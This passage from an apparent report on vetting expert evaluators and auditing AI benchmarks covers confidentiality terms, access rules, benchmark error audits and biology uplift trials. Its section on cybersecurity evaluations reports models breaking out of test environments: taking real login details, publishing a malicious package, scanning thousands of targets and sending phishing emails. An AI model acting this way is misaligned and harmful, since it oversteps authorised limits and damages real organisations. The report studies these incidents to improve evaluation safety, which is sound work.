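Confidentiality terms can discourage testers from seeking support. The contract excerpts OpenAI has published allow testers to disclose information that is already public or that a court demands, for example, but they contain no exception for counselling. A tester who is upset by something an unreleased model wrote may not know whether they can tell a therapist about it, so the contract should say that they can.

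### What each check costs

An organisation has five main ways to decide who gets access or to reduce the risks of granting it. The table compares them, and its entries are judgements based on how these checks normally work.

| Check | What it is good for | Delay | Effect on foreign experts | Effect on independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of interests | Conflicts that honest people admit | Hours | Small | Small |
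| Confidentiality agreement | Discouraging careless or deliberate disclosure | Days, or weeks if a university's lawyers object | Hard to enforce abroad | Large if the developer controls publication |
| Background check | Known crimes, sanctions and serious debts | Days to weeks | Slower, because records differ between countries | Moderate if the developer sees the results |
| Government clearance | Access to classified information | Months | Excludes most of them | Replaces dependence on the developer with dependence on a government |
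| Access in stages | Limiting what any one person can leak | None at first, then weeks | Small | Large if the developer alone decides who advances |

A declaration takes almost no effort, and a false one gives the organisation clear grounds for ending the contract. But the organisation can't use a declaration to identify a liar in advance.

Background checks mainly find people who have already been caught doing something wrong. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 would deliberately misuse access, and a check flags 80% of such people and 5% of everyone else (invented figures, and probably generous ones). Of 1,000 applicants, it flags about 51, of whom at most one is dangerous. An organisation that rejects everyone with a flag turns away about 50 honest people. It would do better to treat a flag as a reason to ask questions, especially if the flag is for an old debt or a minor conviction.

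Government clearance involves a deeper investigation, but people usually can't apply without a sponsor, and in the United States it is generally open only to citizens. Evaluators need it when their work requires classified information about a threat. The Frontier Model Forum thinks outside assessment may be particularly helpful in such areas, because developers may lack the necessary data or expertise. For other work, requiring clearance would exclude most of the world's virologists and nearly everyone who can judge whether a phrase is a threat in a particular foreign city. Clearance also may not reveal a conflict of interest, such as a candidate's plan to found a rival company.

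Confidentiality agreements have a less obvious drawback, which is that they can limit what assessors publish. OpenAI reviews assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and must approve them. In one excerpt from its contracts, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and any work the assessor produced by using them. Another excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential. An assessor who found a serious failure before launch would need written permission to publish it, and might not be allowed to show anyone the clause requiring that permission.

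Some terms are looser. One excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts results from publicly available models. OpenAI has approved several critical-risk assessments for publication, including reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, but those reports can't show how often it has refused permission or asked for changes. AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to keep full editorial control. A developer that needs to protect real secrets could agree beforehand on a list of what it may remove, accept a deadline for its review, and let the evaluator say publicly when the developer has removed something.

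### Access in stages

Staged access limits the damage from a bad decision. If 40 testers each have an independent 1% chance of leaking something, the chance of at least one leak is 33%. If only five of them see the most sensitive material, the chance that it leaks is about 5%.

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access, which an organisation can grant in stages. A new tester can start with a product that is already public, where there is little to leak, then move to an unreleased model with all its safeguards, then one with some of them, and finally one with none. OpenAI gives outside assessors deeper access only when an evaluation requires it. An organisation can also require the tester to have handled the previous stage well.

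This doesn't suit every role. A bench virologist who judges how much a model helps a novice needs a model that doesn't refuse, so weeks of work on the public version would reveal little about the risk. The virologist could practise on harmless laboratory questions and then move directly to the last stage, on a supervised computer.

Deciding whom to trust with access has become more important as developers open up more of their internal systems. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier AI companies committed in September to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Apollo warns that these evaluations may be of little use if evaluators lack the access they need. If a developer alone decides who moves to the next stage, it can hold back a critic without formally rejecting them. The developer should therefore have to give a written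 reason each time it refuses to advance an evaluator, and someone outside the company should be able to review it.

### What the law accepts as a qualification

Many organisations will hire a supplier to vet individual experts rather than do it themselves. Legal rules about evaluators require less than one might expect, so they may not make this much safer.

The most detailed is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers of the most advanced models can sign this voluntary code as a way of complying with the AI Act. It requires evaluation teams to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk, and gives three "indicative qualifications":

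- a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience
- having designed or developed an evaluation method for the risk that is published, and either peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

Any one of these qualifications is enough. An epidemiologist with a doctorate would probably qualify for a team on biological risk, despite being unable to tell whether a model's advice would work in the lab. The second qualification comes closest to a work sample because it requires having built an evaluation, but a widely used method can still be bad.

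Signatories must normally also use independent external evaluators who are "adequately qualified". Under the Code's definition, evaluators must have "significant domain expertise for the systemic risk" and be "technically skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations". They must also have "appropriate internal and external information security protocols in place" and, if they need access to commercially confidential information, have "agreed to protect" it.

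This definition is better than a list of degrees because it covers evaluation work and the handling of information. But it has no test or pass mark, so in practice the developer decides who meets it. The Code also lets a developer rely on an external evaluator's assurance that its staffing is adequate. It does protect evaluators' independence in one useful way, by forbidding signatories to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of evaluators' tests without permission.

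Under the Code, a developer doesn't need an external evaluator if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It is also exempt if it can't find anyone adequately qualified, provided it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, though the Code doesn't specify how much more cautious it should be. Some exemption is reasonable, since qualified people may all be busy, but a developer could also find nobody because its pay was too low or its publication terms were unacceptable.

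California passed two laws in September 2026. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises the first, which will require AI auditors to register with the state from January 2029 before they can sell or conduct certain audits. Auditors can't seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. The summary mentions fees, information and rules of conduct, but no examination, so a registration number will help customers find an auditor's record but won't prove that the auditor is competent. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules, presumably because their profession already has similar ones.

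The second law could be a better check on competence. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a scheme in which the state will designate "independent verification organizations" with "demonstrated expertise" in assessing AI risks. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says the framework is voluntary and will also require credible methods and independence. The strength of the check depends largely on what counts as demonstrated expertise. The state has until January 2028 to act, and working groups will help develop the criteria.

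| Rule or proposal | What it accepts as evidence of competence | Does it test competence? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, evaluation teams | Degrees, publications, past methods or years of work | No |
| EU Code, external evaluators | Expertise and experience, as the developer judges them | No |
| California's AB 1405 | None beyond registration, going by the official summary | No |
| California's SB 813 | "Demonstrated expertise" | Possibly, once the criteria exist |
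| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | "Deep relevant technical expertise" | No |

An accreditation scheme would need common standards, and these have plenty of support. Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of them, and that California's governor asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to define an adequate AI audit. If an accreditor emerges, it could give every applicant the same model with planted weaknesses and see which weaknesses each one finds. That would cost more than checking CVs, but the accreditor would only have to test each supplier once, and every customer could use the result.

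### When an evaluation reaches real companies

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, a Claude model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. All six involved an evaluation environment belonging to Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. The models were asked to find hidden information in a simulated network. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did.

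The six runs affected three organisations. In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and the models took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. In the last, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

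Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. It says that either company could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, and that it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* blames "human oversight" for the choice of name, which had passed a background check because the real website wasn't widely known. OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar case in Irregular's tests and called it a misconfiguration of the testing environment. The Record reports that Meta disclosed one too, and that Irregular hasn't said how many incidents there were in total.

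Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic describes three incidents, each with a different scenario. Irregular may mean only the case with the real company's name, the main subject of its post. None of the companies says who should have closed the connection, so it isn't possible to divide the blame between them.

UK AISI had a different problem in the same month, with models that it had deliberately given internet access. It wanted them to be able to download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off some safeguards to measure what they could do. OpenAI reports that the institute found 19 cases of models going beyond what it had authorised, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Record, Anthropic's Mythos 5 sent phishing emails to real software developers. The institute thinks one possible cause is that it named the networks the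 models could attack and some that they couldn't, but didn't explain what they were allowed to do on the internet. It noticed the activity three days after the evaluation started and contained it within about an hour.

Both organisations specialise in this kind of testing. A supplier can be excellent at designing realistic attacks and still make mistakes in keeping them away from real companies, which is a different skill. A customer that checks only whether a supplier's staff understand cybersecurity will miss this risk.

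Reading a sample of records afterwards isn't enough either. A customer who read 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, chosen at random, would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. For a 95% chance, the customer would have had to read about 55,000. Irregular adds that the incidents usually happened late in a run, after hundreds of steps. It also says that ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what a model does in such a test, because the model is supposed to be attacking something.

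Testing the boundary itself is easier. Before each round, an engineer who didn't build the environment can try to reach an outside address that the customer owns. During a trial run, the customer can trigger a harmless but forbidden connection and time how long the supplier takes to notice and stop it. Both sides can also separately write down what the environment allows and compare their answers. This would probably have exposed the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Irregular now plans to document each set-up more clearly and recheck fictional names before every run, since someone can register a matching domain at any time.

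These checks take time, and evaluation schedules are short. Irregular says its evaluations typically take 48 to 72 hours. The EU Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but that includes designing and adapting them, which a supplier may already have done. A customer that wants results within days should at least know which checks the supplier will skip.

### Questions to put to a supplier

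"We have a network of leading experts" tells a customer almost nothing. Specific questions are harder to answer with marketing:

| Question | A useful answer | An answer to follow up |
|---|---|---|
| Who did this work? | Each person's role, relevant experience and hours, under a code number if necessary | The size of the network |
| How did you test each of them? | Sample items, the pass mark and individual scores | "They all have doctorates" |
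| How many did you reject, and at which stage? | Numbers for each test | "We take only the top 1%" |
| Who could gain from the result? | Declared interests, and what the supplier did about them | "We have no conflicts" |
| Who checked that the test couldn't reach real systems? | A named engineer, a date and a record of the attempt | "It runs in a sandbox" |
| Could you trace our runs if you found a fault in three months? | A stored record of the settings used in each run | "We would investigate" |
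| Who may subcontract? | Named firms, with the customer's permission | "Trusted partners" |

The question about tracing comes from an SC Media commentary, *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, which compares evaluations with ordinary software releases. When a release goes wrong six months later, the company wants to know which version ran, what settings it used, and who approved it. An evaluation should leave the same record, because otherwise one faulty configuration casts doubt on every result the supplier has produced.

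A supplier's rejection rate is only partial evidence of how well it screens applicants. If 30% of applicants are competent and the supplier accepts 90% of all applicants, at least two thirds of the people it accepts are not competent. But a very high rejection rate doesn't guarantee good screening, because an advertisement that promises easy money may attract thousands of unqualified people. The customer should therefore ask what the rejected applicants failed, and try a few of the test items on an expert it already trusts.

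Subcontracting can make all of a supplier's other answers unreliable. A supplier may test its own graders carefully and then, two days before a deadline, send 500 outputs to a firm that tests nobody. The contract should require the customer's written permission to subcontract, the same tests for the subcontractor's staff, and a record of who judged which output. These terms should also cover individual experts, since a professor who passes half of the cases to a graduate student is subcontracting the work.

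## Checking experts' work after they are admitted

People who passed every entry check still make mistakes, get tired and take shortcuts. Several widely used benchmarks written or reviewed by qualified people have turned out to contain many errors.

### What audits of expert-built benchmarks found

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions in more than a hundred subjects. Most of its nearly 1,000 contributors were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees, and its reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific papers, used its own agent and some independent specialists to audit the 321 chemistry and biology questions that contain no images. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported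 about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives a figure slightly lower than 30%.

That is about 93 questions, or less than 4% of the whole exam. The audit didn't cover the mathematics questions, for example, so 29% isn't an error rate for the whole exam. An answer that contradicts a paper may also be right, since the paper may be mistaken or the agent may have misread it.

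The exam's organisers responded with their own review. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, report that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a biology, chemistry and health subset. Counting every question that at least one reviewer disputed would raise the figure to 25%. They estimate 15.4% for the whole public set, after checking a sample of 300 questions, removing or revising others with similar faults, and checking a new sample of 300. With a sample of that size, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 11% to 20%.

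The organisers' figure is lower partly because several reviewers looked at each question and contributors could defend their answers. Having several reviewers sometimes helped. For example, one knew of a decades-old paper, unfamiliar to the others, that was essential to confirming an answer. Contributors were less neutral because they stood to gain prize money and co-authorship. Phan and colleagues also point out that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search can't confirm. That is a fair objection to FutureHouse's method, but it also means outsiders can't easily check those answers.

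In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions using outside experts, AI models and a final round of expert decisions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. A revision could concern the question, the answer or only the explanation, and many uncertain questions needed a specialist the team didn't have, so the 73% of questions revised or left uncertain is not the share with wrong answers. The eight models they tested scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected version, so the errors had probably made models look weaker than they were.

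FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians, had an even higher error rate. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would now check them. According to the June results in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which is 42% of the original 350. This figure applies to the whole benchmark, unlike the one from FutureHouse.

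In an earlier check, expert reviewers had re-reviewed a random subsample, and Epoch AI had estimated an error rate of about 1 in 20. Chance can't explain the difference. If 42% of the problems were faulty, even a sample of 20 would contain at most one faulty problem only about 0.03% of the time. The earlier reviewers must have missed most of the errors, used a narrower definition of an error, or looked at a better batch of problems. Epoch doesn't give a cause in its update.

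OpenAI's two audits concern coding benchmarks, in which a program tests whether the model's code works. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, and three software experts had independently reviewed each one before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

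Those 138 problems were the ones most likely to be faulty, because a model can't reliably pass a test that rejects correct answers. The audit found about 82 bad problems, or 16% of the full 500. The true share could be higher, since nobody audited the other 362, but it is unlikely to be near 59%.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken, and engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. If the 445 unflagged tasks were all sound, that makes 27% or 34% of the public tasks broken. The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so we can't tell how many broken tasks the filter missed or how often the engineers would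 call a sound task broken.

| Benchmark | What the audit covered | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (FutureHouse) | 321 chemistry and biology questions without images | An AI agent and some specialists | Literature contradicts about 29% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (organisers) | 300 questions from the public set | University experts, with replies from contributors | Experts disagree with 15.4% |
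| FrontierMath | All 350 problems | An AI-assisted review, then people | Errors in 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 problems that a model often failed | At least six engineers per problem | Faults in 59.4% of these, or 16% of the benchmark |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 suspicious tasks out of 731 | AI agents with a researcher, and five engineers per task | 27% or 34% of the benchmark broken |

### Why qualified people let the errors through

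There is little evidence that these projects hired the wrong experts. Experts approved the problems in SWE-bench Verified in 2024, and engineers found the faults in 2026. The later group had more people per problem and could use a model's repeated failures to decide where to look. Hiring engineers with better CVs in 2024 might have made little difference.

For Humanity's Last Exam, **hurried review** is a better explanation. Phan and colleagues told reviewers that they needn't verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes or if they lacked the knowledge. A reviewer who follows these instructions mostly checks whether a question is clear, original and difficult. The rule is understandable because about 13,000 questions reached human review. Reviewing each question once would take about 1,100 hours in total at five minutes per question, or 13,000 hours at an hour per question.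 The organisers could still have kept the quick review for the first round and then had someone solve the 2,500 questions they eventually chose.

FrontierMath probably had a similar problem, since a typical question takes a specialist several hours to solve. For a mathematician, reading a proposed solution and finding it convincing is much easier than solving the question.

The exam's incentives made matters worse. It offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship for anyone with an accepted question. A question could qualify only if several leading AI models failed it. A contributor could meet this condition by writing a very hard question or by accidentally recording the wrong answer.

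Keeping only the questions that models fail can turn a low error rate into a high one. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and the models failed about 13,000 of them. Suppose that 5% of the attempts had a wrong answer key (an invented figure), and that the models never happened to give the same wrong answer as the key. Those 3,500 attempts would then make up 27% of the questions that reached the reviewers, and any errors the reviewers missed would stay in the set. This is only a rough illustration, because some attempts were probably new versions of the same question.

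The main flaw in the coding benchmarks was **faulty test code**. Their tests came from real software projects, where programmers had written them to check one specific change. One problem in SWE-bench Verified is to change how a tool reads Python code. Its tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name. Another problem's description covers one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests check fixes for three. An expert in Python can solve either problem as described and still fail its tests.

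Bad tests can also raise scores, so an organisation that looks for errors only where models fail will miss some of them. For 9.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the main fault engineers chose most often was that the tests check too little, which means a model could pass with an incomplete solution. In SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning included a detail it had memorised from the project's later release notes.

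Each of these causes needs a different remedy. Stricter vetting would help if reviewers didn't know their subject, but it wouldn't give them more than five minutes, change what contributors are paid for, or fix a test that requires a particular function name.

### When experts hand the work to a model

Experts may also use AI to do the work for them. 404 Media reported in September 2026 that contractors had been removed from OpenAI projects for using AI, and described an instruction not to use AI detectors. The contractors were producing training material and rating answers, so the report doesn't show how often people do this in safety evaluations. But a contractor who grades answers for an evaluation can save time in the same way.

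If graders copy a model's verdicts, the evaluation partly measures whether that model agrees with the one being tested. The two models may make the same mistakes, and the graders would then mark those mistakes as correct.

An organisation can reasonably choose not to use AI detectors. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model wrote 10% of the explanations experts submit, and that a detector flags 80% of these and 5% of those written by people. Of every 100 explanations, it would flag about eight written by a model and four or five written by a person. More than a third of the accusations would be false, and people who write formal English as a second language might be wrongly accused more often than others. An organisation that doesn't use detectors still needs another way to notice copying.

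An organisation can check whether graders are copying a model by comparing their mistakes with the model's. It collects ten cases that a popular model gets wrong and experienced graders get right, then mixes them into the normal work. A grader who is right 85% of the time on such cases has about a 1% chance of getting five or more wrong, while someone who copies the model will get nearly all of them wrong. The cases must not be especially hard for people, or honest graders will make the same mistakes. Even then, a match justifies asking the grader about their reasons rather than dismissing them immediately.

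The organisation can also reduce the incentive to copy from a model. Someone who earns a fixed amount per verdict can double their hourly pay by letting a model do half the work. Paying by the hour, with a realistic number of verdicts expected per hour, makes this less tempting. If AI help is acceptable for part of the job, the organisation can provide an approved tool and record its suggestions and the expert's changes.

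### Hidden known-answer items

The most direct way to monitor graders is to mix cases with established answers into their work without telling them which ones. They should know that their work includes such cases, because this is fairer and encourages them to stay careful.

A simple rule is to flag anyone who gets 15 or fewer of 20 hidden items right. The same binomial formula used for entry tests gives the chance of a flag:

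| Grader's true accuracy | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 85% | 17% |
| 80% | 37% |
| 70% | 76% |
| 60% | 95% |

The rule usually flags a grader whose accuracy has fallen to 70% and rarely flags one at 90%, but it usually misses a smaller decline from 90% to 80%. Repeating the check improves detection, with two rounds catching 94% of graders at 70%.

But repeating the check also produces more false alarms. A grader who stays at 90% through 12 rounds in a year has a 41% chance of being flagged at least once. Suppose 10 of 100 graders have slipped to 70% and the rest are at 90%. In one round, the rule flags seven or eight of the graders who slipped and about four of the others, so about a third of the flags are mistaken. A sensible response to a flag is therefore to give the grader another 20 items and talk through the ones they got wrong. Only 0.2% of graders at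 90% would fail both sets, compared with 58% of those at 70%.

The benchmark audits suggest that hidden items may have wrong answers too. If the answer key is wrong for two of the 20 items, a grader who is 90% accurate is flagged 23% of the time instead of 4%. Hidden items therefore need the same checks as the answer key of an entry test.

A single total can also hide the most serious mistakes. If two of the 20 items are dangerous answers and a grader passes both but gets everything else right, the grader scores 18 and no one investigates. The organisation should count serious misses separately and investigate even one or two of them.

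Hidden items take up paid time, which limits how many an organisation can use. If they make up 5% of the work, a grader will have handled 400 outputs by the time they complete a set of 20. A grader who is 70% accurate will have got about 114 of the 380 real verdicts wrong by then. It makes sense to use more hidden items in a grader's first weeks and fewer later. When a second set confirms a problem, somebody else has to regrade the work done since the last good result, or the errors will stay in the evaluation after the grader has gone.

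### Second reviews and repeated cases

Hidden test items work only where there is an established answer, and experts may eventually learn to recognise them. To check the real work, a second expert judges a random share of the cases, perhaps one in ten, without seeing the first expert's verdict.

The second reviewer has to work independently. In the second round of review for Humanity's Last Exam, reviewers saw the comments from the first round. This saves time, but a reviewer who reads that a colleague found a question excellent may look less carefully for mistakes. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI asked engineers to form their own view of each task before seeing the automated analysis. The best way for a second reviewer to check an answer key is to solve the question without it and then compare answers, though this takes much longer than reading the solution.

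Two independent reviews can also be used to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. For example, if one reviewer finds 30 errors in a batch and a second finds 24, including 18 of the same ones, the second reviewer found 60% of the errors the first one did. If the second reviewer also found about 60% of all the errors, the batch has about 40. Together the two found 36, so about four remain. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from the number of marked animals they catch again. The calculation assumes that every error is equally easy to find, but some errors are hard for everyone, so the real number remaining is likely to be higher.

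The organisation can add extra reviews where it expects problems. Phan and colleagues used signs such as a contributor's low acceptance rate to identify other questions that might need removing or revising. The organisation should keep these reviews separate from the random ones, because only the random ones can give an error rate for the work as a whole.

Repeated cases, which measure consistency during a trial session, can later show whether a grader's standard is drifting. A grader might rate an answer dangerous in January and borderline in June, after reading thousands of worse ones. If every grader becomes more lenient in this way, their agreement will stay high, so a second review won't reveal the change. The organisation can detect it by repeating some of January's cases in June.

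### Paying people to find errors

Reviewers usually earn the same whether or not they find a mistake, so they have little reason to spend an hour on a question that looks fine. Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind Humanity's Last Exam, tried to correct this after the exam's release by announcing a bounty for people who reported major errors in the questions or answers. If several people reported the same error, only the first got the reward.

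A bounty has to be quite large to pay for careful work. Suppose it takes an hour to check a question properly, a reviewer's time is worth $60 an hour, and 15% of the questions contain an error that the reviewer will find. The reviewer breaks even at $400 per error. Once the easy errors are gone and only 5% of questions are faulty, the break-even bounty rises to $1,200. If the bounty stays the same, reviewers will stop looking while the question set still contains errors, and the drop in reports may look like proof that the set is clean.

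It seems better to pay reviewers for their time and add a smaller bonus for each confirmed error. Planting a few errors in every batch gives reviewers something to find even when the material is good, and shows whether they are still looking. Someone also has to check the reported errors, or reviewers will earn more by objecting to everything. That person should hear from the question's author but shouldn't let the author decide, since authors may lose money or credit if they admit a mistake.

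### Requalification when the task changes

An expert's good record applies to the task they earned it on. A psychiatrist who has graded replies to depressed adults for six months may be much less reliable when the project moves on to teenagers with eating disorders. The organisation should retest experts when the subject, the grading instructions or the type of output changes, and possibly when a new model replaces the old one.

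The retest can be short if it focuses on what is new. Hidden items from the old task won't help and could mask a problem, since a grader who gets all of them right but only half of the new ones may still have an acceptable total score.

Comparing everyone's results helps avoid blaming a grader for unclear instructions. If only one grader gets worse after the instructions change, that person may need training or a different role. If nearly all of them get worse in the same week, the new instructions are probably unclear.

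### What a report should disclose about its experts

People outside the organisation can't inspect its hidden items or second reviews, so they depend on what it publishes. In 2025, Wei and colleagues produced a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines. A similar checklist would suit question writers, reviewers and graders, whose mistakes affect the result just as much.

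An invented example of a useful statement for a virology evaluation would be:

> Nine virologists graded the answers. All had done bench work with the relevant type of method in the past three years. We tested 31 applicants on 20 cases with a pass mark of 16. Eleven passed, and two of them later withdrew. Graders earned $90 an hour and took an average of six minutes per answer. They could use reference works but not AI. A second grader judged a random 15% of the answers without seeing the first verdict, and the two agreed on 81% of them. One grader owns shares in the developer and did not grade its model.

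This takes less than a page and lets a reader look for each cause of the benchmark errors. Readers can assess expertise from the experience and test results, spot a hurried review from the minutes per answer, and consider incentives from the pay and shareholding. If a program does the grading, the report should also state who checked the program's tests against correct solutions written in different ways. For sensitive subjects, the organisation can describe the group without naming its members, although in a very small field even a job history may identify someone.

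Existing reports vary a good deal in how much they disclose about their checks. Phan and colleagues published their reviewers' instructions, the five-minute rule and the prizes, so outsiders can work out what probably went wrong. OpenAI says how many engineers examined each task and calls them experienced, but doesn't say how it chose or tested them. Epoch lists how many problems it corrected and removed in each part of FrontierMath but not the types of error, so readers can't tell whether the writers, the reviewers or the procedure needs to change.

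An organisation should also correct its report when somebody finds a mistake. If it regrades 400 answers after discovering that one grader was unreliable, it should publish the old and new scores and explain the change, because other people may already have relied on the first version.

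## Where expert judgement of danger has been tested and where it runs out

Hidden items and second reviews can show whether an expert still catches errors in a model's answers, but not whether the expert is right about how much the model raises the risk of real harm, which is what the people deciding on a release want to know. Biology offers a chance to check that judgement, because in 2025 OpenAI asked specialists how much its models would help a novice, and that summer other researchers gave leading models to novices in a laboratory.

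### What OpenAI's specialists concluded

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. Seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a variant that didn't refuse harmful requests. They tried potentially dangerous biological tasks, then filled in a survey on how well the model had done, how much it would help users of different skill levels, and how it compared with other tools they knew.

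The experts gave the model an average of about 7.7 out of 10 for success on the tasks they tried. It matched a specialist at finding and explaining knowledge, but did worse when it had to carry out a task itself. The experts thought it could particularly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, because they already have laboratory experience and judgement. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and some of the model's mistakes could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work. The experts worried most about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

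These comments are more cautious than one might expect from the score of 7.7, because the score measures how the model did with specialists, not novices. The card also gives only the average, which could hide a lot of disagreement among seven people.

The expert panel informed OpenAI's decision to apply its "High" risk safeguards but did not settle it. OpenAI had set the "High" level at meaningful help for a novice trying to cause severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help, but it applied the safeguards because earlier models were already close to the threshold and this one was slightly better.

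OpenAI later wrote that specialists had done the same exercise for GPT-5, scoring how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. It also wrote that it had shared the exercise in the system cards for both launches. But the overview of biological evaluations in the GPT-5 card lists five sets of questions and no expert panel, which makes it hard to compare the specialists' views of the two models.

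### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and nobody taught them laboratory methods. The main measure was the share who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus used in research. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group they came from.

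Four of the people with models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, as did five of those without (6.6%). With so few successes, this difference could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible both with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters and with models raising it 2.6-fold.

Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in the trial, which also included measuring small volumes and quantifying RNA. They estimated that models make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis afterwards, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

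Other results also suggested that the models helped somewhat. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. On the cell task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they finished about six days sooner. But models often gave wrong answers about which DNA sequences and reagents to use, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

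Help with one stage of a job may barely change how many people finish it. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of novices can do the first stage, 20% the second and 50% the third. If the stages are independent, 6% complete all three. A model that raises the first figure to 75% raises the completion rate only to 7.5%, or about one extra person in a group of 77. An expert could correctly rate the help with the first stage as excellent and still misjudge its effect on the whole job.

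The trial also doesn't rule out that the models helped, because it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared people who had OpenAI's o1 and the internet with people who had only the internet, but was also too small to give statistically significant results.

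### Does the trial show that the specialists were wrong?

The trial fits the specialists' comment that inexperienced users would still need practical skills. It can't test most of their other conclusions, for several reasons:

- **The models were different.** ChatGPT Agent isn't among the models that Hong and colleagues list, and participants got GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end.
- **The tasks were different.** The specialists worked at a computer on potentially dangerous tasks. The novices did harmless laboratory work, and the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials.
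- **The people were different.** The trial admitted only people with no more than two weeks' practical experience of the main methods. It therefore says nothing about graduate students, whom the specialists expected to benefit in particular.
- **The time was limited.** A determined novice could continue for longer than eight weeks. Participants also weren't allowed to study the tasks outside the sessions.

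The trial shows that treating a score for usefulness as a prediction of success can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models did better than experts on some computer-based biology tasks. In the laboratory, however, almost nobody finished. A specialist who reads a model's written answers sees the part of the work where the model is strongest.

### Expert forecasts and what happened

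The trial also tested experts more directly, because some of them had predicted its outcome. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. The table gives each group's median forecast for the core tasks, along with the rates that Hong and colleagues had assumed when they planned the trial.

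| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
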